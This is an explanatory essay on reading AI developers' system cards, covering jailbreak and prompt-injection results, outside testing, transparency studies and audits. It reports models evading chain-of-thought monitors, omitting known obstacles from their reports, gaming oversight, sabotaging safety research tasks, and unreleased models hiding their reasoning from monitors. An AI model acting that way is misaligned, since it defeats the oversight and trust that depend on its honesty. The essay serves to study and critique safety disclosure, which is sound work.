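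The safety overview comes next, and many readers will stop there. It mostly gives comparisons without figures, such as that GPT-6.2 Astra shows "more signs" of evaluation awareness than its predecessor. These comparisons are based on measurements, but OpenAI chooses which to put first. Mowshowitz quotes seven points from the overview, and four of them report something getting worse. Besides Astra's increased evaluation awareness, the models left known obstacles out of their reports more often. They also became easier to jailbreak, meaning that a cleverly written prompt could more often get round their refusals. OpenAI then changed which high-risk requests they refuse. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

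The overview of the GPT-6 Astra card also had seven points, and only one of them, on monitoring, reported that a safety property had declined. OpenAI is evidently willing to put bad news there, but readers need the later chapters to learn how serious it is.

The chapter on data and training gives little detail. In the GPT-6 Astra card it takes up about one page, where OpenAI says that it used "diverse datasets", filtered them partly to reduce personal information, and trained the model to reason before it answers. Most of its rivals could give the same description. According to the Polish news site Geekweek, in *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, OpenAI gave a similar account of the version of GPT-6.2 that it added to ordinary ChatGPT conversations a week after the main release.

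The pages on internal deployment describe how OpenAI controls its own staff's use of the models. Mowshowitz summarises the GPT-6.2 controls as similar to those for customers. The GPT-6 Astra chapter mentions encryption, monitoring and an initial period of restricted use, but gives no figures, such as how often monitoring led to human review or how many jobs the reviewers stopped. OpenAI could probably publish such counts without helping an attacker, and they would give readers something closer to a measurement of the controls.

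OpenAI then assesses the models against its thresholds. This assessment began on page 71 of the GPT-6 Astra card, and OpenAI moved it to the second chapter for GPT-6.2. OpenAI groups many of the tests by the threshold they help to assess, High or Critical, and puts others under "additional informational assessments". Readers can see which measurements OpenAI meant to count towards each verdict, but not how it combined them. Outside results may also conflict. Mowshowitz reports that AISI's cyber tests placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier, while those by Irregular, a security company, found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Neither result could raise the rating, because both models were already rated Critical, OpenAI's highest level.

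The safeguards chapter includes threat models, which are descriptions of how harm might occur. One is that research agents might obtain login credentials or a model's weights and then run without authorisation. Threat models are hypotheses and don't show that the harm is likely, but readers can use them to see what the safeguards should prevent and to look for dangers the company has overlooked.

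In the rest of that chapter, OpenAI describes its monitoring and calls these safeguards its strongest yet. It also says that at launch it plans to offer a version of Astra that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests, but only to a separately approved group called Daybreak Red. Readers will learn only later whether OpenAI kept that group small.

About 50 pages of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card cover alignment and the related question of whether monitors can follow the model's reasoning. OpenAI also changes its alignment tests between cards. On 22 September it noted that it had updated some of them and had put GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Anyone who compares a later model's results with the figures in the main text may therefore be comparing results from different tests.

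### How to read a table in a card

One table in the GPT-6 Astra card reports how well three models resist a fixed set of jailbreaks about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Each figure is the share of attacks in which the model refused to give unsafe help. The figures are easy to misread without the test conditions, which OpenAI explains in the surrounding text.

The results in an OpenAI system card can depend on which version of each model was tested and at what settings. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from versions later than the ones it launched, so they may differ from the figures in the older cards. For an August update to the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI ran all safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, because that is how most people use the models. A model that reasons for longer might do better or worse. Outside testers may test a different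 version. SecureBio, for example, tested what it called a "representative launch candidate" of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Readers also need to know which safeguards were on during each test. For the jailbreak table, OpenAI attacked the model without the classifiers and other protections that surround it in ordinary use, so real users should find it harder to get harmful answers than the table suggests. For a nearby table on users under 18, OpenAI tested the models with its protections for teenagers in place. The two tables therefore measure different things, even though both report safety and a higher score is better in both.

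The choice of baseline affects this table most. OpenAI had other AI models write the attacks and instructed them to defeat earlier GPT models. It acknowledges that the lower scores of GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore expected. Suppose that an old model and a new one each fall for 10% of all possible attacks, and that an attack that beats one is no more or less likely to beat the other. If testers keep only the attacks that beat the old model, the old model will score 0% and the new one about 90%, although the two are equally safe. OpenAI's selection was probably less extreme, but it may explain some of the improvement in the table.

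GPT-6 Astra could have learned to recognise a particular attacker's style during training, so half the attacks came from an attacker whose work OpenAI had not used to produce training data. A high score on those attacks is better evidence that the model can resist unfamiliar ones. This doesn't remove the bias against the older models, because that attacker had also targeted them.

The range in brackets after each figure is a 95% confidence interval. For example, if a model refused 190 of 200 attacks, its score would be 95% and the interval would run from about 91% to 97%. The interval accounts only for the chance that testing 200 similar attacks would have given a different score. It does not account for how real attackers' methods may differ from those tested, or for errors OpenAI may have made in grading.

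A high score for single attacks can also hide a weakness against persistent ones. In another test, OpenAI let attackers adjust their approach after each answer, and counted the model as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. If the attempts were independent and the model resisted each with probability *q*, then:

chance of resisting all n attempts = q^n

Small changes near the top of the scale matter more than they seem to. A model that resists 99% of single attacks would withstand 100 in a row only 37% of the time. In tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads, GPT-6 Astra's success rate at resisting these attacks was 99.79%, up from 96.23%. Its failure rate therefore fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

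### How other developers' documents compare

OpenAI and Anthropic report general capabilities in different places. The cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 assess them in detail, from software engineering to financial analysis, while OpenAI puts much of this material in its launch announcements. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. A customer who reads only the announcement will get a more favorable view of the model than one who also reads the card.

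Both companies report on thresholds and use outside testers, but they have disclosed different amounts of outside work on biology:

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Date | 3 September 2026 | 17 November 2026 | September 2026 |
| Thresholds | Critical in cyber, High in biology | The same, and High in self-improvement for Astra only | Below CB-2 |
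| Outside testers | AISI, Apollo Research, Gray Swan, SecureBio | AISI, Irregular, SecureBio, Sequitur Research | Outside organisations for risks such as autonomy, but no comparable assessment disclosed for biology |

The GPT-6 Astra system card is 28,000 words long, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online collection that turns developers' documents into trading cards. Anthropic's system cards can also be very long. The model welfare assessment in the Claude Mythos Preview card runs from page 144 to page 182, according to *Section 5* of the card's online summary.

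Model welfare is the clearest difference in subject between the two companies' cards. Anthropic asks whether its models have experiences or interests that matter for their own sake. The summary also gives a practical reason for asking, that a distressed model might act against its developer's intentions. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has chapters on health, hallucinations and alignment before the thresholds, but none on welfare.

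Anthropic reported Claude Opus 5's own estimate of the chance that it is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests count morally. The estimate was 41%, compared with 24% for Mythos, as Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5*. It fell to between 15% and 35% when Anthropic gave Opus 5 the draft of its card and extensive internal documents. Mowshowitz called this "stacking the deck", and suspects that models give low numbers only because developers have stopped them from giving higher ones. The fall shows how much the estimate depends on what the model has just read. The estimate is a self-report, and nobody has an independent measure of welfare to compare it with.

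Other developers have published more regularly since 2025. Free Systems lists 28 documents from nine companies, including nine from OpenAI, seven from Anthropic, three from Meta, two from Google DeepMind and one each from xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Meta had released no technical report for Llama 4, but it has entries for three models from August and September 2026. xAI released its Grok 4 card six weeks late and has a card for Grok 4.6 dated August. Google's two entries are Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from September. The Chinese entries are Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, from August.

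These counts are a poor measure of openness. The collection is selective (it omits Claude Mythos Preview, for example), and a company that releases more models will have more cards. The public may also learn more from a short card that gives the results of a dangerous-capability test than from a long one that omits them.

Cards from different developers may also need to cover different things. OpenAI can describe classifiers, account monitoring and restricted access because customers use its main models through its own services. When a developer lets anyone download a model, as Chinese companies often do and OpenAI did with gpt-oss, users can run it without those protections and can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. A card for such a model needs to report what the model can do after someone removes its refusals, because the developer can't add safeguards to copies that people already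 have.

### What cards leave out, and why

Even the longest cards omit much of what a reader would need to repeat the company's work. Some of these omissions are better justified than others.

Developers say little about training data. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding technical details of GPT-4, and both can apply here. A company that has spent heavily on choosing data doesn't want rivals to copy its choices, and a list of the dangerous biology papers it had removed would help an attacker find them. But safety hardly justifies withholding the broad proportions of web pages, books and computer code. Meta published these proportions for its first LLaMA model.

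Competition is also a more plausible reason than preventing misuse for withholding the total computing used in training. The figure would help rivals estimate a developer's costs and efficiency, but it would not help anyone make a weapon. The omission matters more now because some legal duties depend on the figure.

The case for withholding test questions is much stronger, because publishing them could spoil the test for later models. Biology questions could also help an attacker. OpenAI kept the two pandemic experts' findings about GPT-6.2 Astra out of its card for a similar reason. Neither reason applies to facts about how a company scored a test, such as the maximum score, which Anthropic left out of its account of its 2025 weapons-planning trial.

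Cards usually contain short excerpts of what a model wrote, not complete transcripts. On 9 September, OpenAI added several to the GPT-6 Astra card to illustrate two kinds of behaviour. In "metagaming", a model reasons about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor it. In "oversight gaming", it also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the intended meaning of the test result. The excerpts show readers how OpenAI distinguishes the two, but the company chose them, so they can't show how consistently it applied the definitions. At the same time, OpenAI removed a chart it thought might confuse people.

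Publishing every transcript could expose private information or company code, because OpenAI built some of its tests from users' conversations and its own staff's coding tasks. Transcripts of successful attacks would also show others how to repeat them. Outside researchers could instead read a random sample under a confidentiality agreement, which would address the concern about selective publication without making the transcripts public.

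System cards show almost no disagreement inside the company. When a company writes "we determined" in a card, readers do not learn whether the decision was unanimous or whether the people who ran a test objected to how their managers interpreted it. Anthropic has come closest to showing disagreement, by surveying employees about Claude Opus 4.6's ability to do research and by saying in 2025 that its staff disagreed about biological risk. Discretion is understandable, since people may speak more freely in private and an opponent could quote a published objection in court. But a company could report that some of its reviewers had dissented, and why, without naming them.

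System cards also often omit explanations for bad results. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to show more curiosity about why some of GPT-6.2's scores had fallen. A drop could mean that the model had become less capable, that it had deliberately underperformed, or that the test was faulty, and each would call for a different response. Security rarely justifies omitting the explanation. If the company doesn't know the cause, it could say so.

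### Addenda, updates and corrections

OpenAI keeps its cards on a website called the Deployment Safety Hub, where many sections have their own page. This makes it easy to link to one finding and to correct a mistake. It also means that a card keeps changing after publication. The GPT-6 Astra card had six entries in its change log by 29 September, less than four weeks after release.

Two of those entries added new products. On 22 September OpenAI added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a week later it added another on "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI published later documents separately from the card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated 7 October, updates the information on the two smaller models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 26 October, covers GPT-6.1 Terra. Although OpenAI calls it an addendum, it has its own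 chapters on training, jailbreaks, health, hallucinations and alignment.

OpenAI was already referring back to safety measures from earlier system cards before GPT-6. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced GPT-5.2 and said the safety approach was largely the same as in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. When OpenAI replaced some versions of GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it applied the safeguards it had described in July. It kept the model names and distinguished the versions by month because the July ones remained in use in some products.

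Short updates save readers from rereading 28,000 words to find the few that have changed. But a reader may need several documents to learn which safeguards apply to one model, and may not be able to tell whether the company retested an old safeguard with the new model or assumed it would still work.

Readers also cannot safely assume that closely related models have the same ratings. Geekweek reports that GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach High for self-improvement, but that the ChatGPT version of GPT-6.2, dated 23 November, did. OpenAI had to disclose this in a separate statement. Some cards cover only part of a model family. The GPT-5.4 card, for example, covered the Thinking version but not the Pro version.

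OpenAI may also publish a card before it has finished testing. When it issued one for the limited preview of GPT-5.6, it said that testing would continue during the preview. That card listed five main points about safety, and the card for the general release, on 9 July, listed six. Publishing early gave the first customers a card to read, but OpenAI soon had to replace it.

Anthropic's cards have change logs too, and some entries are corrections that an outsider would have had trouble making. Anthropic rechecked Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, and flagged 11 cases in which the multi-agent version had reached the answer in an unintended way. When Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those problems, the model still solved eight of them, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Although the change is small, readers can see from the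 entry how the error arose and how Anthropic fixed it. For the single-agent version, Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring set-up.

Other entries record changes to the product. A safeguard originally limited the help Claude Fable 5 would give with developing advanced language models. Anthropic later changed the safeguard so that requests that trigger it go to an Opus model instead. Anthropic then updated the card's description, removed a footnote that no longer applied, and clarified that some concerns about the model's welfare related to the earlier safeguard. The revised card is more useful to people using Fable 5 today, but it is a worse record of what Anthropic knew and did when it released the model. A developer could meet both needs by keeping every dated version online next to the current one.

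### Cards and risk reports

Anthropic makes part of its argument about safety in its risk reports, where it assesses all its models together and examines how well its safeguards have worked in practice. It disclosed the eleven-month gap in its biological classifiers there. OpenAI puts more of its material on company-wide controls and risks in its system cards than Anthropic does, in the chapters on internal deployment and threat models.

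Anthropic has good reasons to put its full risk argument in a separate risk report instead of in every system card. The danger from a new model depends partly on a company's existing models and protections, and repeating the whole argument each time would make the cards even longer. But a risk report covers several months and comes out after they end, so people may use a model for some time before they can read the company's fullest assessment of the risk.

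The division also makes individual claims harder to follow. For example, the material on Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 is spread across four documents. The threshold is in the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the explanation of its new wording is in the card for a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. The test results are in the joint card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's statement that its models may nevertheless give significant uplift to relevant threat actors is in the August risk report, published two months after the joint card.

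## What outsiders can check

A reader who gathers all four documents about Mythos 5 can judge whether Anthropic's argument is consistent, but can confirm few of the facts in it. For any card, what outsiders can confirm depends on what else they have access to:

| What an outsider needs | What it makes checkable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The public model | How the released product behaves | The launched GPT-4 refuses a request that GPT-4-early answered |
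| The test questions, grading rules and settings | The scores in the card | Claude Opus 4 did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons |
| A version without safeguards | What the model could do if its safeguards failed | GPT-6.2 Astra struggles to come up with new biological threats |
| Internal records | What the company did | Anthropic's classifiers screen conversations for biological misuse |

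An outsider usually needs both the questions and an unrestricted model to repeat a test of dangerous capabilities. Most people can get only the public model. OpenAI stated in its GPT-5.5 card that the results in its cards come from offline tests unless it notes otherwise. Someone who tries similar prompts in ChatGPT is therefore testing a different set-up, so a different result doesn't prove that the published figure was wrong.

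Readers cannot assume that scores from different cards are comparable. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with its latest scores.

### What the scoring studies measured

Several groups have tried to measure how much developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies a score out of 100 for what they disclosed about their main models, including training data, computing, the models' properties, their release and how people use them. The researchers asked companies to submit reports on their own practices. For six that did not, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers gathered the information themselves, using AI agents to help with the search and reviewing everything the agents found.

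The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers changed many of the questions and added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. But six companies scored in both years also did worse. Anthropic lost 5 points, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Some companies also stopped publishing facts they once disclosed. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing it used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

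IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggested that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one.

The finding most relevant to system cards is that companies published many test results but often said little about their methods. They gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used.

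The *AI Transparency Atlas*, by Mamirov and colleagues, scores models on how thoroughly public documents describe them. An automated system searches for the documents, and three language models decide by majority vote whether the documents cover each topic in detail, only mention it, or omit it. Safety tests and critical risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, make up 45% of the total score. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3.

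By this measure, xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. xAI did very well here and very badly in the other study partly because the Atlas gives most weight to published material on safety, whereas Wan and colleagues also asked about data, computing and use. Neither score shows whether a company's safety tests were any good. An automated reader can find a detailed passage on jailbreaks, but it cannot assess whether the testers tried hard enough.

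The Atlas is more useful for finding subjects that developers neglect. Deception, hallucinations and child safety were each worth 4 points per model, so the 50 models could lose at most 200 points on each subject. They lost 148 on deception, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety.

In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 individual test results, rather than whole documents, covering 5,816 models. They checked whether each result came with basic settings, such as the wording of the prompt and how much randomness was allowed in the model's answers. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the results. For tests reported by both developers and outsiders, the outsiders supplied the settings 16.6% of the time and the developers never did.

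For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, the results came from a single party. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than 5% about half the time. Those cases may not be typical, because people are more likely to repeat popular or disputed tests. Still, the differences are a good reason not to read much into a lead of a few points that only the developer has measured.

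### The review of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

A close reading of one card can find problems that these scores miss. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers assessed the documents and did not test the models.

Researchers found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results. Some depended on the company's internal testing software or proprietary methods, and others required a very large computing budget or settings that customers could not select. An outsider who got a lower score would not know whether Anthropic's figure was wrong or the set-up explained the difference. The researchers found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

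Their second criticism was about the card's emphasis. Anthropic reported in the card that AISI found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at blocking prompt injection and handling the risk of self-harm. Anthropic disclosed all this beneath a reassuring headline, which the researchers called the clearest sign that the company had presented the model as better than the evidence showed. They saw comparable regressions in OpenAI's documents on GPT-5.5.

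Readers can assess this complaint without access to the model by comparing the summary with the results further down. They also need the underlying rates, since a sevenfold increase from 10% matters far more than one from 0.1%.

Simula credited Anthropic with giving more information than OpenAI and Google about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination, the presence of test material in training data. But Anthropic had stopped publishing some details about contamination, a decline in openness that a ranking of companies would not show.

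The researchers also objected to a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. A hidden safeguard undermines outside testing because a tester who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the model is incapable or the safeguard reduced its performance. When Simula published its review, outsiders could not test either model at all because Anthropic had shut both down worldwide to comply with a US export control directive.

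### STREAM, a checklist for chemical and biological tests

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for what a developer should report about each chemical or biological test. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, and a reviewer gives a full point, half a point or nothing for each one that applies. It covers tests with fixed questions or tasks, and leaves uplift trials and red teaming for later versions.

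The information has to be in the card itself, even if a test's designers have already published it elsewhere. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can give it to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and print that body's statement in the card, so that readers don't have to rely only on the developer's word.

STREAM assesses only how tests are reported, so a card could get full marks for a badly designed test if it gave enough detail for readers to notice the flaws.

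The 33 questions about biological weapons in the Claude Opus 4 card show how the standard works. The table gives the main question from each group of criteria, with an answer based partly on a review by Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*

| Group | Main question | The Claude Opus 4 result |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | What ability does the test measure, and what score would matter? | Knowledge of biological weapons, with a threshold of 27; no sample question |
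| Construction and grading | How many items are there, and of what kind? | 33, but it is unclear whether they require recalling facts or planning |
| Elicitation | How did the testers bring out the model's best performance? | Not described in full |
| Performance | What was the score, and how uncertain is it? | 17 |
| Baseline | How do people do? | The score counts questions on which the model beat experts |
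| Interpretation | What does the developer conclude, and what would have changed its mind? | ASL-3 risks not clearly ruled out; no combination of results that would have changed this |

The score itself is fairly informative. If the 33 questions are a fair sample of similar ones, a 95% confidence interval for a score of 17 runs from about 12 to 22, well below the threshold of 27. But readers have no way to know what the threshold means. A score below it would be more reassuring if the questions required planning than if they tested obscure facts. Publishing one sample question, with the dangerous parts removed, would help readers judge this.

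Reed and two colleagues, who had all helped to write the standard, applied it to the cards for Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these cards because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025. The best-reported test in the o3 card met, at least in part, 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. The best-reported test in the Claude card met 11 of 23, and no test in the Gemini card met more than 5 of 19. The cards had different strengths, and together they met 16 of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, so each company could have improved its card a good deal by copying the others.

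No card met the other seven criteria, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full, and stating what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. Anthropic had published a threshold for each test but had not explained which combination of results would have changed its overall conclusion.

The same review shows how an omission can mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test in which the model picks a single answer. The equal scores suggested no progress. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, but OpenAI didn't warn readers that the easier format might not distinguish the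 two models.

Google left out experts' scores, so readers could see that Gemini 2.5 Pro had improved on earlier Gemini models but not how it compared with experts. Reed and colleagues added the missing scores and found that the model was ahead of experts on three tests and roughly level on the other three. The virology comparison was uneven because the experts had taken the harder version of the test.

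A full account of elicitation can also expose errors. The World Class Bio correction that Infobae reported arose from a difference in web search settings. A reader could have spotted that difference if the settings had been listed beside each score.

AI companies do not all agree that this much should be public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* puts only the main findings, results on public tests, study limitations and similar material in the public tier. It reserves in-depth methods and fully specified threat models for trusted networks, and private datasets and specific vulnerabilities for even fewer people. That caution is reasonable for methods that could help an attacker, but not for many of the details that STREAM requires, such as the number of questions or how the graders worked. A developer that withheld its whole method because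 part of it was sensitive would leave readers with little more than its conclusions.

### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

Even with better reporting, outsiders would need to run a test themselves to see what result they get. SecureBio, for example, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. Its account became public on 2 December.

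SecureBio tested versions of the same model with different safeguards. Some had the full protections that customers would get. In others, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block biological requests but left the refusals it had trained into the model. One version, which testers call "railfree" and OpenAI never released, had neither. By comparing them, SecureBio could tell which layer of protection had stopped a request.

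The model scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology knowledge test, compared with 21.6% for the median expert. It did equally well on a newer edition that is harder to pass by taking shortcuts. Both scores were about three points above GPT-6 Astra's. The model did slightly better than its predecessor on a test about human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and on World Class Bio.

SecureBio left refused questions out of these scores. When OpenAI estimated the hidden ability of GPT-Rosalind-6, it had counted refusals as correct answers, which can only raise a score. SecureBio's method doesn't assume this, but its scores will be too high if a model refuses the hardest questions. Scores from the two methods are therefore not comparable, even on the same questions.

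Two further tests required the model to work through long tasks. In one, it had to rebuild published AI tools for biology from the papers that describe them. The railfree version achieved between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published performance, beating it in some cases. In the other, the model had to find ways past the software that DNA synthesis companies use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The railfree version scored 69.8%, slightly below the 72.8% scored by GPT-6 Astra's railfree version.

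The most important finding came from this second task, when SecureBio counted how often each version refused to attempt it:

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Railfree | 0% |
| Classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| Full protections (three configurations) | 100% |

Earlier OpenAI models that SecureBio tested without classifiers refused every request, but GPT-6.2 Astra almost never refused. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio said that this reduces the direct risk, but that a user could apply the same method to a harmful sequence.

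SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Ordinary customers probably didn't encounter the fault, because the classifiers blocked these requests throughout the assessment. But an attacker might get past the classifiers, and OpenAI can turn them off for trusted customers. In either case, the next barrier would be the model's own refusals, which had nearly disappeared in the first version.

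This is one of the best documented cases of an outside test changing a model before its release. SecureBio found a fault in a safeguard, the developer repaired it within days, and the public learned the figures from SecureBio. Apollo's advice against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 may have concerned a more serious problem, but readers had to rely on Anthropic's account of the fix.

SecureBio also depended on OpenAI at almost every step. If OpenAI had provided only the version with full protections, SecureBio would have seen it refuse every request and found nothing wrong. OpenAI chose when to provide access, which left 18 days between the first access and the final report, and it decided whether to act on the findings.

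SecureBio protected its independence where it could, keeping control of its methods while OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model. It also published a review of its own work against AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent assessments. In its published principles, SecureBio commits to following rules that build on this standard in every assessment. These rules make SecureBio's reports easier to trust, but they don't require developers to give outside assessors access.

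SecureBio measured the final 100% with the same test that had revealed the fault, so the result doesn't show whether OpenAI restored the model's caution about dangerous biology in general or mainly about requests like those in the test. Testing the model on requests OpenAI had not seen would give better evidence of a general repair.

Even testers with good access may not find everything a model can do. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability without the public version's guardrails. According to Engadget, AISI stressed that its results were a minimum and that the model's true abilities were probably greater.

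### Models and promises that a card does not cover

A system card describes a model that a company has decided to release, but companies use some models internally for months before releasing them and never release others. In November 2026, Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had warned about unreleased models more powerful than those on sale. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, Axios cited more than two dozen sources. The sources described models that hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. In some tests, the systems were reportedly difficult or even impossible to control. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models.

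OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

The number of sources makes the report hard to dismiss, but they were anonymous, and outsiders cannot tell which models they meant or how often the behaviour occurred. A system card would normally give those details. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state, but the public doesn't see them.

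Similarly, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and never made it available, so the company had no legal duty to publish a report on it. The public therefore knows far more about GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI considered safe enough to release, than about the model between them that failed. Researchers could learn a great deal from the failed tests, and a company could publish the results without releasing the model.

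Developers can also revise the safety frameworks that define their thresholds, so a card's conclusion that a model is below a threshold may not hold under a later version. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks. A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Zhu then checked whether a reader of the company's own account of the revision would have learned of each change.

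Some accounts identified a change only vaguely, for example by naming the general subject without mentioning whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. Zhu therefore calculated two rates:

- strict rate = (unmentioned changes + vaguely mentioned changes) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = unmentioned changes ÷ all material changes

Companies clearly announced about 36% of material changes, hinted at 34% and left out 30%. The strict rate, which counts hints as failures to announce, was therefore 64%, and the lenient rate was 30%. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. By the strict measure, companies failed to announce 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings.

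These figures don't prove that companies hid changes deliberately. Summary writers may describe the changes they think most important and overlook the rest. That would explain many omissions, but it doesn't easily explain why weakenings were left out more often. The count also treats minor and major changes alike.

The coding also warrants some caution. An AI system from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round, and the documents included Anthropic's own framework. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked the rest. Repeated runs by the AI gave similar results, but no second person coded the documents independently.

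Developers can make revisions easy to check by publishing a marked-up copy that shows every change, as Anthropic has done for its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2. Zhu examined one of these revisions in full and found that the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's other notes omitted one and described another only vaguely. By contrast, xAI published four revisions without saying what had changed. In nine cases, companies replaced a file without giving it a new version number or address, so two readers could have different documents with the same name.

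SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its modified framework and justify material changes, but not to list each one. Zhu argues that the law should also require the list. A company can give a sincere reason for revising its framework without telling readers that it has dropped a particular promise.

### The case for audits, and the objections

Outsiders can see some of a model's behaviour and, with effort, changes in a company's published promises, but not the company's internal records. Brundage and colleagues argue that independent auditors should have secure access to those records, the model's internal workings, the training process and details of how computing is allocated, and should be able to interview staff. The auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm even if only the company's own staff and software use it.

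The strongest argument for giving auditors access to internal records is that some claims can't be checked any other way. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 had to judge Anthropic's conclusion from the evidence it had chosen to publish. Nobody outside the company could have known that some of Anthropic's biological classifiers had been off for eleven months. An auditor with access to the logs might have found out much sooner. Auditors could also read internal test results for models that a company later shelves.

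Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine more of the organisation, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception by the company. The first level matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues propose that the leading developers reach the second soon. The top two are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

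Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and might gain from a larger market for audits. But they take the difficulties seriously, including the risk that an audit could become a box-ticking exercise, especially as AI auditors lack the settled rules that accountants have. The paper suggests that auditors set their own criteria instead of accepting the company's, and that a separate body oversee them, like the one that supervises accounting firms in the United States.

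Another difficulty is that an auditor has a reason to be lenient if the company chooses and pays it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that companies be unable to shop around for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditors and the companies they audit. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits, and until someone finds one, this objection will remain largely valid.

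Companies may reasonably worry that giving auditors access will expose secrets. Each additional person who can see a model's internal workings gives an attacker another way to steal the model, and the same is true of dangerous biological findings. Letting only part of the audit team inspect the most sensitive material, on the company's premises, would reduce that risk but not remove it.

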